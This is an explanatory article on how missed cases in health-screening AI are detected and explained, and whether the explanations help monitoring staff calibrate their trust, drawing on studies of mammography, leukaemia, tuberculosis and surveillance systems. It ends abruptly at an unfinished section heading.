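# Explaining the cases that health-screening AI misses, and whether the explanations calibrate trust

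## Missed cases, explanations and calibrated trust: the basic terms

Health services use software to search large numbers of people for the few who probably have a disease. Some of these programs read mammograms or photographs of the retina. Others monitor hospital records and alert staff when a patient's measurements suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All of them miss some people who have the disease. When a miss is discovered, software can often produce an explanation of that person's result. The people who oversee the system read the explanation and adjust how much they trust the system. Whether they adjust in the right direction and by the right amount is a question for machine learning, medicine, and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

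### From a score to a flag

Most screening systems give each person a score, say between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the person's data resemble those of people who had the disease. Whoever sets the system up chooses a threshold, and the system flags everyone whose score reaches it. Flagged people go on to further tests or a specialist's review, while the rest get a reassuring letter or, on a hospital ward, nothing.

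Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. A missed case, or false negative, is a person with the disease whom the system does not flag, or an event it does not flag, such as a patient's sudden decline on a ward.

An invented example shows how these terms relate. A programme screens 10,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease, using a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

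| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Do not have it | 995 | 8,955 | 9,950 |
| Total | 1,035 | 8,965 | 10,000 |

Ten of the 8,965 unflagged people had the disease, or about 1 in 900. Each person's chance of having it before the screening was 1 in 200, so not being flagged is somewhat reassuring. The ten missed people are also a fifth of everyone who had the disease. Both figures are correct, but someone who hears only the first will probably judge the system differently from someone who hears only the second. Overall accuracy is less useful than either figure. This system is correct for about 90% of people, while a program that flagged nobody would be correct for 99.5% and miss all 50 people with the disease.

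Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 90% and cuts specificity to 80%. Misses then fall from ten to five, and false alarms rise from 995 to 1,990.

How much a lower threshold helps depends on the margins of the missed cases. A case's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, a missed person who scored 0.57 is a near miss, and a threshold of 0.55 would have caught her. But a threshold low enough to catch someone who scored 0.08 would flag almost everybody.

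A per-case explanation describes why the system gave its output for one case, rather than how it works in general. Many are attributions, which divide the score among the inputs. An attribution might show how much fatigue raised the score and how much a normal blood count lowered it. For an image, the attribution is usually a heatmap (or saliency map), which colours the regions that most influenced the score. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the case for the system to flag it, such as a lower haemoglobin reading.

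An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the software computed, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a human expert. It can easily be one without the other. For example, a heatmap centred on a shadow in the lung will satisfy most radiologists even if the score came from a text label in the corner of the film. Explanations of misses also tend to lead to the conclusion that the patient's case was atypical, meaning that it was unlike most of the cases the system learned from because it was rare or subtle, or because another condition masked it.

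### Who reads the explanations, and what they decide

Monitoring staff are the people who review a deployed system's outputs and errors. They might include a hospital's clinical safety lead, a radiologist who audits missed cancers, or a data reviewer in a public-health agency. They are usually not treating the patients whose cases they review. They decide, alone or through a committee, whether to keep the system as it is, restrict it to certain patients or settings, change its threshold, or withdraw it. *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) describes such an arrangement in the pilot of Sepsis Watch, a sepsis-prediction system, where the governance committee received feedback after a month of use and made several changes to the workflow.

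Staff want to know why each miss happened because the number of misses is rarely enough to decide what to do. If ten missed cases scored just below the threshold, that is a reason to lower it. If all ten were people under 40, that is a reason to stop using the system for that age group. If all ten trace back to a broken data feed from one clinic, someone should repair the feed.

Part of this work will become compulsory in the European Union. *Article 26* of the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), as published online by the European Commission, lists the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. These organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. The Commission's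 *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date when the rules start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, EU legislators agreed in May 2026 that AI-enabled medical devices belong in that group.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary of trust comes largely from research on aircraft, ships and factories, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the output. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill. A nurse may trust a sepsis alert but be too busy to act on it, while a radiologist may distrust a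 program but follow it because the department's protocol requires it. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer reliance from a trust questionnaire, or trust from a log of what people did.

Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In screening, over-reliance can be hard to notice. In *MDEF-AI*, a conceptual paper, Karraz and Shahin (2026) hypothesize that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is well, regardless of the system's miss rate. They leave this for others to test.

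Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a system can go from excellent to mediocre while users' trust falls only slightly. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to a particular moment and situation.

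People use "calibrated trust" for all of this, but for missed cases it matters a great deal whether trust only matches the results' overall reliability or also distinguishes between individual results. Suppose a reviewer correctly believes that an unflagged person in the invented programme has a 1 in 900 chance of having the disease. Her trust in the unflagged results matches their overall reliability exactly, but she doesn't know whom to call back because she trusts all 8,965 results equally.

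Suppose that eight of the ten missed people were among 500 unflagged people who take a drug that hides a key symptom. About 1 in 60 people in that group has the disease, compared with about 1 in 4,200 of the other unflagged people. A reviewer who learns this can trust the AI's negative results less for people who take the drug than for everyone else, and a clinic that retests the 500 will find most of the missed people. To calibrate trust case by case, the reviewer would also have to distinguish the eight from the other 492.

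A clinician can also tell good outputs from bad ones and still be badly calibrated overall. She may always feel less comfortable with the wrong results than with the right ones, yet trust the system so much that she acts on all of them. Researchers measure the ability to tell outputs apart, separately from overall trust, with the failure-detection AUROC. This is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct decision above a randomly chosen wrong one, and a value of 0.5 means the signal is useless. Fully calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability, both across kinds of case and from case to case.

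### Explanations after a miss and explanations beside live advice

An auditor reading an explanation of a missed case already knows that the patient had the disease and that the output was wrong. She wants to find out why, and her decisions will affect future patients. A clinician who sees an explanation beside live advice, by contrast, does not know whether the output is right, may have very little time, and has to decide about the patient in front of him.

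Researchers have studied the live setting far more than the audit, so it is tempting to borrow the results. The trouble is that the ways to go wrong are different. An explanation cannot lure an auditor into accepting a result that she already knows to be false. An experiment in which heatmaps led radiologists to follow bad advice is therefore weak evidence that heatmaps do harm in an audit. (An auditor can still draw the wrong general lesson from a heatmap, but that is a separate failure and needs its own experiment.)

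An auditor may find the explanation of a miss convincing, and it may even be faithful, but that doesn't show that anyone would have noticed something odd in it before the miss was known. They could have noticed only if explanations of wrong outputs looked different from explanations of right ones, and an auditor who reads only misses can't compare the two. In the invented programme, a clinician who read the explanation for every unflagged person would read about 900 explanations of correct results for each explanation of a miss.

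### The case for explanations

For clinicians, much of the argument concerns responsibility. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found a recurring worry that doctors who cannot see how a system reached its output have difficulty justifying it, contesting it or judging how much weight to give it. Opacity also makes it harder to investigate why a patient came to harm. Yet the usual position in this literature is that the clinician remains responsible for the diagnosis. Researchers proposed explainability more often than any other design remedy, in 24 of the 140 studies.

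Regulators make a similar case for both settings. In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts define a device's "logic" as information about how it reached a result, and explainability as the degree to which a person can understand that logic. They write that transparency helps people "detect and investigate errors or a decline in performance", and separately that access to a device's logic helps users assess its output critically when making decisions about care. In the first statement, transparency includes the training data, known failure modes and clinical study results as well as per-case explanations, so the statement is weak evidence that the agencies are confident an attribution or a heatmap will expose an error.

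US rules on decision-support software come closer to addressing individual cases, but only for a narrow class of products. Congress exempted some of this software from regulation as a medical device in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which products qualify. Under the fourth criterion, the maker must intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or corrupted inputs, and adds that it helps to show clearly how the logic applied to that patient.

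The FDA connects the criterion with automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. The bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. When software misses a case, the risk is the second error. The FDA adds that urgency makes the bias worse, citing one paper from a 2004 aerospace conference. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, so programs that read mammograms and retinal images do not have to meet this criterion.

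The European Commission's *Article 14* is broader. Suppliers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly with the tools available, override or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

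These expectations assume that a reader who sees why the system erred will learn when to doubt it. In the invented programme, the reviewer reads that a patient's score was too low to be flagged because a drug had hidden a symptom. From then on, she doubts the system whenever it doesn't flag someone who takes that drug. This works only if the explanation is faithful and the same cause lies behind other misses. She must also be able to recognise that cause in later patients before anyone knows whether they have the condition, and lower her trust for those patients without lowering it for everyone else.

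Lee and See's account suggests one way the last step can fail. They separate information about performance (what the automation does) from information about process (how it operates), and they expect people to trust a system more when they can understand its algorithms and find them suited to the task. News of a miss is performance information and gives a reason to trust the system less, but the explanation that comes with it is process information and may give a reason to trust it more. A reviewer could reasonably end up trusting the system more for most patients, but it would be a mistake to extend that trust to the patients on the drug.

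Existing research does not settle whether readers make this mistake. Strong and colleagues found 57 studies that measured trust, but only six measured calibration. Browne and colleagues argue that work on calibrating trust should consider the whole deployment process, not just explanations. They cite pathologists who wanted to know how many and what kinds of cases a program had learned from, much as they would want to know where a colleague had trained.

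## Finding the cases the system missed

False alarms are easy to find because flagged people get further tests. In the invented programme, these tests show within weeks that 995 of the flagged people do not have the disease. Nobody tests the 8,965 unflagged people, so the ten among them who have the disease go undetected until they fall ill or somebody looks for missed cases.

Misses are hard to count when a system first goes live. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammogram-reading software at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. After about two weeks, they could see that the software would have recalled too many women for further tests. Its recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3% at the two screening services, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader,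 so they made its threshold stricter. They had no such figure for misses, because a cancer that the software overlooked might not be found for another three years.

Some programmes never learn how many cases their system missed. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, points out that a programme cannot show that a negative result is safe if it rarely tests the people who get one.

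Staff who look for missed cases can wait for later diagnoses, compare the software's results with a human reader's, retest a random sample of unflagged people, or retest those who scored just below the threshold. The misses they find, and can therefore try to explain, depend on the method they choose.

### Waiting for later diagnoses

An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Cancer registries collect diagnoses from across a region or country, so a screening service can search them for women it did not flag who were later diagnosed with cancer.

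The matching greatly increases the number of misses found. In the larger part of their study, Kelly and colleagues ran the software on old mammograms from 115,973 women and checked their outcomes over the following 39 months. The women had 2,001 cancers, of which 876 were found at the original screening, 336 were interval cancers, and 789 were found at the next screening round. The software's sensitivity was 91.3% for the 876 cancers found at the original screening and 54.1% for all 2,001, so it missed about 76 of the first group and about 920 overall. A safety lead who had only the first group would see about a twelfth of the misses, and these would be unrepresentative because human readers had found all 76 cancers.

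Many studies stop at the first list. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, counts only seven that linked unflagged women to a cancer registry, while the other six reported only the cancers found at screening. (Elsewhere the review credits eleven of the studies with including interval cancers, so the exact split is unclear.)

Not all 920 should be treated as mistakes by the software, though. The first human reader's sensitivity by the same count was only 43.7%, and some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent on the day of the screen. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists in Bergen re-examined the screening images for 46 interval cancers, knowing where each tumour had later appeared. In 8 cases they found an obvious sign at that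 spot, which the original readers should probably have acted on. In 10 they found a subtle sign that would not necessarily have justified a recall, and in 9 a non-specific one. In the remaining 19 they found nothing that warranted a recall, even with hindsight. Software can still produce a heatmap for those 19 cases, but there may be no error to explain.

An interval cancer is a miss by the screening programme, but not necessarily by the software. Moshina and colleagues later ran a commercial program called Transpara on the 46 screens, and it gave 17 of them its highest risk score, 10. Another ten scored 8 or 9, which is high enough for the program to mark a suspicious spot on the image. The most suspicious mark was on the cancer in 16 of these 27 cases and somewhere else in 11. The program therefore missed 19 of the 46 cancers if a high score counts as detection, and 30 if the most suspicious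 mark must also be on the cancer. Monitoring staff need to settle which definition of a miss they are using before they ask for explanations, because the 11 cases with a high score but the top mark in the wrong place need a different explanation from the rest.

Follow-up loses some people. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases of interval cancers can be incomplete, and they had to add known cases until each service's rate matched the one in national records. They also excluded women who had neither a later screen nor a recorded cancer, and acknowledge that this may have removed underserved women who could not attend regularly. If the software does worse for those women, the list of misses will not show it.

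Interval cancers take so long to count that an explanation of a missed case may describe software the hospital no longer uses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading in about 106,000 women. The trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, which showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the trial's 20% margin. By then the software had been updated. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, whereas Moshina and colleagues tested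 version 2.1.

### Comparing the software with a human reader

Where a person already reads the same data as the AI, staff can find misses within days by looking for cases where the two disagree. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes this as a common approach for software that looks for things radiologists also report. The approach treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer.

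*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that a Mayo Clinic laboratory in the United States uses to search blood and bone marrow samples for the few leukaemia cells that may remain after treatment. A technologist checks every result. In the first six months, technologists checked 874 samples and found 13 positive ones that the network had classified as negative. Twelve were atypical in some way. The thirteenth was typical, but the network had found 17 leukaemia cells, just below its threshold of 20.

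Misses are harder to spot than false alarms, even when a person checks everything. Seheult and colleagues explain that a technologist can concentrate on the cells the network labelled as cancerous and discard the mislabelled ones. But a cancer cell the network overlooked could be in any of the normal categories, among hundreds of thousands of other cells.

This method is limited to cancers that a human reader can see. The 19 cancers that left nothing to act on in the Bergen images would not have shown up as disagreements. Neither will cases where the reader and the software make the same mistake, which become more common if the reader sees the software's output first and goes along with it. The misses that reach the auditor are therefore the ones that look obvious to a radiologist. That could easily give her too low an opinion of the software, because she sees every cancer that her colleagues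 caught and the software missed, but may never see a list of those the software caught and her colleagues missed. Kelly and colleagues, who had both lists, simulated replacing the second human reader with the software. The new pairing missed 40 cancers that two humans had detected, and detected 231 that two humans had missed.

The method also stops working once software reads images alone, because the hospital then has no radiologist's report to compare with the software's. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss letting software report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. UK rules do not currently allow this, because a human must sign off each report, but one such product already has European approval. Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports could replace the comparison with radiologists' reports,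 since staff seldom file them for medical devices. They suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the software calls normal.

### Retesting a random sample

Suppose the reviewer in the invented programme picks 500 of the 8,965 unflagged people at random and sends them for the full diagnostic test. The average number of missed people in such a sample is 500 × 10/8,965, or about 0.6. Each of the ten missed people has a chance of 8,465 in 8,965 of staying out of her sample. The chance that all ten stay out, leaving her with no miss to explain, is roughly that fraction to the power of ten, or 56%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would need to test about 2,300 people.

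She also learns little about the system if she finds no missed cases. If it had missed 50 people instead of ten, its sensitivity would be below 50%, but she would still have about a 6% chance of drawing 500 people and finding no missed cases among them.

A random sample of the people a system cleared can be scaled up to estimate how many cases it missed in total. *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China* reports a study that screened schoolchildren for scoliosis, a sideways curvature of the spine, with AI-assisted surface scans. Researchers X-rayed all 185 students who screened positive and confirmed scoliosis in 160. They also X-rayed a random 300 of the 4,841 who screened negative and found scoliosis in two. Each student in that sample represents about 16 who screened negative, so the two misses imply about 32 in the whole group. That gives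 a sensitivity of 83.2%, compared with 98.8% (160 out of 162) if only the two observed misses are counted. The 83.2% estimate is imprecise because it depends on two students. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 missed students to about 116, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 98% and 58%.

Weighting corrects the count of missed cases but doesn't provide more cases to explain. The Shanghai researchers can estimate that about 30 more students have an undetected curve, but they can investigate only the two they found, which are too few to reveal a pattern.

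Seheult and colleagues also audit random negative samples to check the network and the technologists together. Senior staff re-analyse 14 samples a month, or 84 every six months, and investigate if they find more than one miss. The laboratory chose these numbers so that a pass would give 95% confidence that at least 95% of its negative results are correct. In the first period, staff found one miss.

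That is a reasonable standard for a laboratory where roughly half the samples are positive, but it would be useless in population screening. In the invented programme, software that flagged nobody would almost certainly pass, because 99.5% of its negative results would be correct.

US rules for cervical smears, which are older than any of these systems, partly address the problem by directing some of the checking at higher-risk patients. Under the text reproduced by omb.report, laboratories must re-read at least 10% of the smears their staff judged negative, including both randomly chosen cases and patients with a higher than average risk. In the invented programme, re-reading a purely random 10% would find one miss on average. A second reader also cannot find abnormal cells that never reached the slide, whereas retesting the patient could.

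### Retesting people just below the threshold

A reviewer who wants to find more misses with the same effort can test the 500 unflagged people with the highest scores. In the earlier example of a lower threshold, five of the ten missed people were among the 1,000 or so highest-scoring unflagged people. If four of those five are in the top 500, the reviewer finds four misses, whereas a random sample of 500 would yield 0.56 on average.

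All four are near misses, however, so she may well conclude that the threshold is the problem. But if eight of the ten people take the symptom-hiding drug, which lowers their scores, the four she finds might be the two who don't take it and two of the eight who do. She would then see the drug in only half of her cases and could put it down to chance, even though all six people she has not found take it.

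Missed cancers can score far below the threshold. A screening service that flagged only exams with Transpara's top score would have left 29 of the 46 Bergen cancers unflagged. Ten of those scored 8 or 9, so a reviewer of borderline cases might have found them, but the other 19 scored 7 or lower.

The distance also varies by disease. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* describes a system in which no ophthalmologist looks at the images that the software clears. A more cautious threshold caught some of the missed diabetic eye disease with little extra reading. For age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, it caught few of the missed cases and required much more extra reading. The study recommends testing selective review of borderline negatives as an additional safeguard. By the study's own figures, that review would be more useful for diabetic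 eye disease than for macular degeneration, and staff who relied on it would overestimate how well the software detects macular degeneration.

A clinic can sample both borderline cases and random ones, as long as it records how likely each person was to be chosen and weights the results accordingly, as the Shanghai researchers did. Most of the misses it finds will come from the borderline cases, and it can use the random sample to estimate how many misses fall outside them.

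### Apparent misses

All of this assumes that the diagnosis is right. When it is wrong, a correct output can look like a miss. In the Bergen study, screening had actually detected one of the 49 cancers originally listed as interval cancers.

Even a few mistakes of this kind matter, because real misses are so rare. Suppose the registry wrongly records the disease in one of every 1,000 healthy people. Among the 8,955 healthy people whom the system did not flag, that creates about nine apparent misses. The reviewer's list now has 19 names, and nearly half are clerical errors. If she asks the software to explain all 19, nine of its explanations will give reasons for missing a disease the person did not have.

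Whether a case counts as missed can depend on the criteria used to classify it. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* tested Siemens software on 990 chest scans. The software overlooked 23 lesions that the study had classed as positive or intermediate and put six others in too low a category, which gave it a sensitivity of 86%. When the researchers reclassified these 29 cases under European criteria from 2025, all 29 were negative. The software had not missed or underrated any of the lung cancers treated during the study. An auditor who reviewed explanations for the 29 cases before the reclassification would have been studying a disagreement about definitions.

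In the retinal study, several of the eyes that readers had labelled as having macular degeneration, but that the software missed, had atypical or overlapping features, including retinal damage from severe short-sightedness. The researchers link these misses partly to constraints on how the readers could label the images.

A poor reference test can also hide misses. *Beyond overall accuracy* cites a study of people who lived with tuberculosis patients. A routine test on a single sputum sample detected only 7 of the 23 cases in that study. If a clinic audited its unflagged patients with that test, it would overlook most of the misses. The test would also make some correct flags look like false alarms. Researchers found tuberculosis in more than 30% of the people with a high software score and a negative first test after taking more samples or following them for longer.

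### Professional guidance and what hospitals do

Brady and colleagues expect any fixed program to become less accurate as scanners, imaging protocols and patients change. Where continuous monitoring is not practical, they advise hospitals to re-evaluate each program on new local cases at least once a year, and again whenever the supplier releases a new version. For software that works without a radiologist, they suggest periodically comparing a random sample of its results with the ground truth.

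Brady and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital cannot calculate sensitivity in real time and that most institutions could not afford to build their own system for continuous monitoring. They are less convincing when they write that users typically catch the software's failures on individual patients before the report is final, because this holds only for misses that the radiologist notices. To find the misses that the radiologist also overlooks, a hospital needs later scans or health records, and Brady and colleagues leave the details to future work.

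Small numbers make it especially hard to tell whether misses cluster in one group of patients. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a service would need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 screens, to check whether the software was within five percentage points of human performance. Their study covered eight weeks at two services and included 73 cancers in total.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift, a gradual change in the data or in performance.

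### Outbreaks and faulty data

Public-health agencies monitor data such as the daily number of cases, hospital admissions and deaths in each county. They can miss events, which may be outbreaks or faults in the data that look like outbreaks. No test comparable to a biopsy can show whether an event was real, so reviewers rely on other reports of outbreaks, or on knowing that a new policy has changed how hospitals record admissions.

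*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes data monitoring at Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group that curates national public health data. Three reviewers are responsible for up to five million data points a day. The team first tried conventional alerts, which software raised whenever a figure was too many standard deviations from its recent average. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day.

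The reviewers had thousands of alerts to check and gave up on them. For 120 weeks, they went back to browsing charts by hand, guided by intuition and what they had heard on the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in indicators that the interface did not show first. People who relied on the data had worried about this, because earlier alerting methods had penalised small counts and smaller populations had gone under-reported.

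When the alerts were dull, reviewers also could not tell whether the day was calm or someone had set the thresholds badly. Joshi and colleagues say this limited their trust in the system. Retuning the thresholds helped little, because engineers tend to adjust them until the alerts match what reviewers expect, and the system then catches only the kinds of event reviewers already know about.

The team replaced the alerts with a ranking. Software scores each data point by how far it departs from its expected value and lists the most surprising first. Reviewers start at the top and stop when continuing no longer seems worthwhile. They can open a row to see figures for the region's neighbours, the larger region it belongs to, and the smaller ones inside it. Over three months the team added filters, then summary displays by place and indicator, then a display of how scores had changed as agencies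 revised their data. The team had registered its measures of success in advance.

Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as when browsing by hand, and five times as fast as with a bare ranked list that the team had tried for 30 weeks. They logged up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before. The paper's abstract presents the 54-fold gain as a comparison with "traditional alert-based methods", but the baseline was the hand browsing that reviewers fell back on after the alerts had failed. Ranking the data seems to have made reviewers about eleven times faster, and the rest of the design a further five times faster.

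This is good evidence that reviewers find more events, although it comes from three people, and reviewers also helped design the system. The team did not measure how many events reviewers still miss, or report whether small regions now get their share of attention. A ranked list also has a threshold, at the row where the reviewer stops reading, and the team says this point depends on her interest and her trust in the system. To find out what she misses below that row, someone would have to check a random sample of the low-ranked rows, just as a clinic would have to retest unflagged patients.

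An earlier project did publish some of its misses. *Multiple Document Representations from News Alerts for Automated Bio-surveillance Event Detection* (Tuor, Anubhav and Charles, 2019) describes a classifier trained to pick out news items about active outbreaks, using 30,893 items that analysts had hand-labelled. The classifier caught 97% of the relevant items in the test data. Analysts then reviewed 122 of its decisions on live news and found that it caught a slightly smaller share of the relevant items than in the test and raised many more false alarms. The paper lists four items that the classifier missed: a tuberculosis epidemic in prisons, a meningitis case, a hepatitis A outbreak in the Mexican state of Sinaloa, and *Legionella* bacteria in a water purification plant.

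Tuor and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training data may have contained too little about these diseases, or it may have contained articles about past outbreaks of them, which analysts would have labelled as irrelevant. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither. The first would call for more examples, and the second for a better way of telling old outbreaks from current ones. The list also leaves out any articles missed before they reached the classifier, which only received those that matched a search for known disease names. A report of an unfamiliar illness might therefore never have been among the 122 decisions that analysts reviewed.

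Neither team tested how explaining each miss to surveillance staff would affect their trust. At Delphi, reviewers can see the extra context for any row they open, but the missed events are in rows that nobody opened.

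## Producing an explanation for a missed case

The simplest way for staff to explain a miss is to calculate the margin, by subtracting the patient's score from the threshold for flagging. Every other method needs the patient's data exactly as the software received them, and the same version of the software. The most demanding methods also need the software's internal calculations, its training data or several newly trained copies of it. A hospital that has replaced its software since the miss, or that stored only the words "not flagged", may not be able to explain the case.

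### The margin

Suppose a clinic screens people for tuberculosis with software that uses fever, cough, a chest film and age. The software gives its scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of disease (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it). The clinic's threshold is −2.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%. One patient with tuberculosis scored −3.8, or about 2%, so the software did not flag her. Her margin, the distance between her score and the threshold, is 1.8.

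A slightly lower threshold would not have flagged this patient. The average score at the clinic is −3.0, so a threshold low enough to flag her would probably flag more than half of the people screened.

A margin is hard to interpret without knowing how other people's scores are spread. This patient's probability fell about ten percentage points short of the threshold, which could easily be mistaken for a near miss. The number of unflagged people who scored between her and the threshold is a better guide, because the clinic would have had to refer all of them to catch her. The margin's precision also depends on how precise the score is. A program that counts cells, like the Mayo Clinic's leukaemia network, shows exactly how far a sample fell short, while a risk band from 1 to 10 gives a much rougher idea.

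### Dividing the score among the inputs

The margin doesn't show which inputs kept the score down. For tabular data, such as symptoms and test results, staff can find out with an attribution that splits the score into a baseline and one contribution per input:

score = baseline + sum of contributions

The baseline is the average score in a comparison group, which here is everyone the clinic screened. The table shows the contributions for the missed patient alongside the average contributions for patients whose tuberculosis the software detected.

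| | Missed patient | Average detected patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Fever | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Cough | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Chest film | −1.6 | +1.2 | −2.8 |
| Age | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Total score | −3.8 | −0.3 | −3.5 |

The missed patient's cough and fever raised her score, but her film and her age lowered it by more.

Log-odds are convenient here because a contribution multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the patient's starting risk. A cough worth +1.1 triples the odds, and a film worth −1.6 cuts them to a fifth. The change in probability, however, depends on the starting risk. An extra +1.1 would take the missed patient from 2% to 6%, but the average detected patient from 43% to 69%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that log-odds are further removed from the model's final decision than probabilities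 are. This drawback matters less for a missed case, since staff can convert the threshold to log-odds too.

#### SHAP

Two methods of calculating contributions, SHAP and LIME, dominate practice, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models for heart surgery. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The program starts from the baseline, adds the patient's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. These changes can depend on the order of the inputs, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

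Leaving fever and age aside, we can suppose that the patient's cough alone would raise the average score by 1.6, her film alone would lower it by 1.1, and the two together would lower it by 0.5. The cough adds 1.6 if it goes in first and 0.6 if it goes in after the film, so it adds 1.1 on average. The film subtracts 1.1 if it goes in first and 2.1 if it goes in after the cough, so it subtracts 1.6 on average. These averages are the contributions in the table.

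Four inputs can be added in 24 orders, but 30 inputs have more orders than any computer could try, so programs sample some of the orders or use a shortcut. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues (2019) found a fast and exact shortcut for models built from decision trees, which are common in hospital prediction software.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of the score meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score. An input that equals its reference value must get zero. If the model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its contribution must not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a rule for scoring a patient when some of her inputs are missing. The usual rule is to fill the gaps with other people's values and average the resulting scores. Whoever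 runs SHAP has to choose those other people, and the choice changes the contributions.

#### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which approximates the complicated model with a simple one that holds only for records similar to the patient's. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her record, gets the software's score for each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. Her score is most sensitive to the inputs with large coefficients in that formula. LIME works even when the supplier keeps the model secret, because staff only need to be able to submit altered records to the software. The copies are random, so a second run can give different coefficients, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns.

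Missed cases pose two problems for LIME. The original version fits probabilities, and the missed patient's is so low that a small change in log-odds alters it by only about a tenth as much as it would alter the average detected patient's. If her margin is large, the software may also not flag any of the altered copies, and the formula will describe differences between scores that are all far below the threshold. Fitting log-odds instead solves the first problem but not the second.

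#### Contributions are not causes

A contribution describes how an input affected the software's output, not how it affected the disease. The film's −1.6 does not mean that a clean film protected the patient from tuberculosis, or even that the film was clean, since a technician may have uploaded another patient's film.

Contributions can also reflect how a hospital treats its patients. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) studied models that predict deaths in hospital and found that a breath volume of 500 ml on a ventilator was associated with a high risk of death, although 500 ml is normal. Staff tend to set the ventilator to a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, for the sickest patients, and may change the setting as patients improve. Hardt and colleagues add that a test is often in the record only because a clinician was worried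 enough to order it. A patient whose decline worried nobody might therefore get a low score partly because nobody tested her, and an attribution that lists only test results would not show this.

### Choosing whom to compare the patient with

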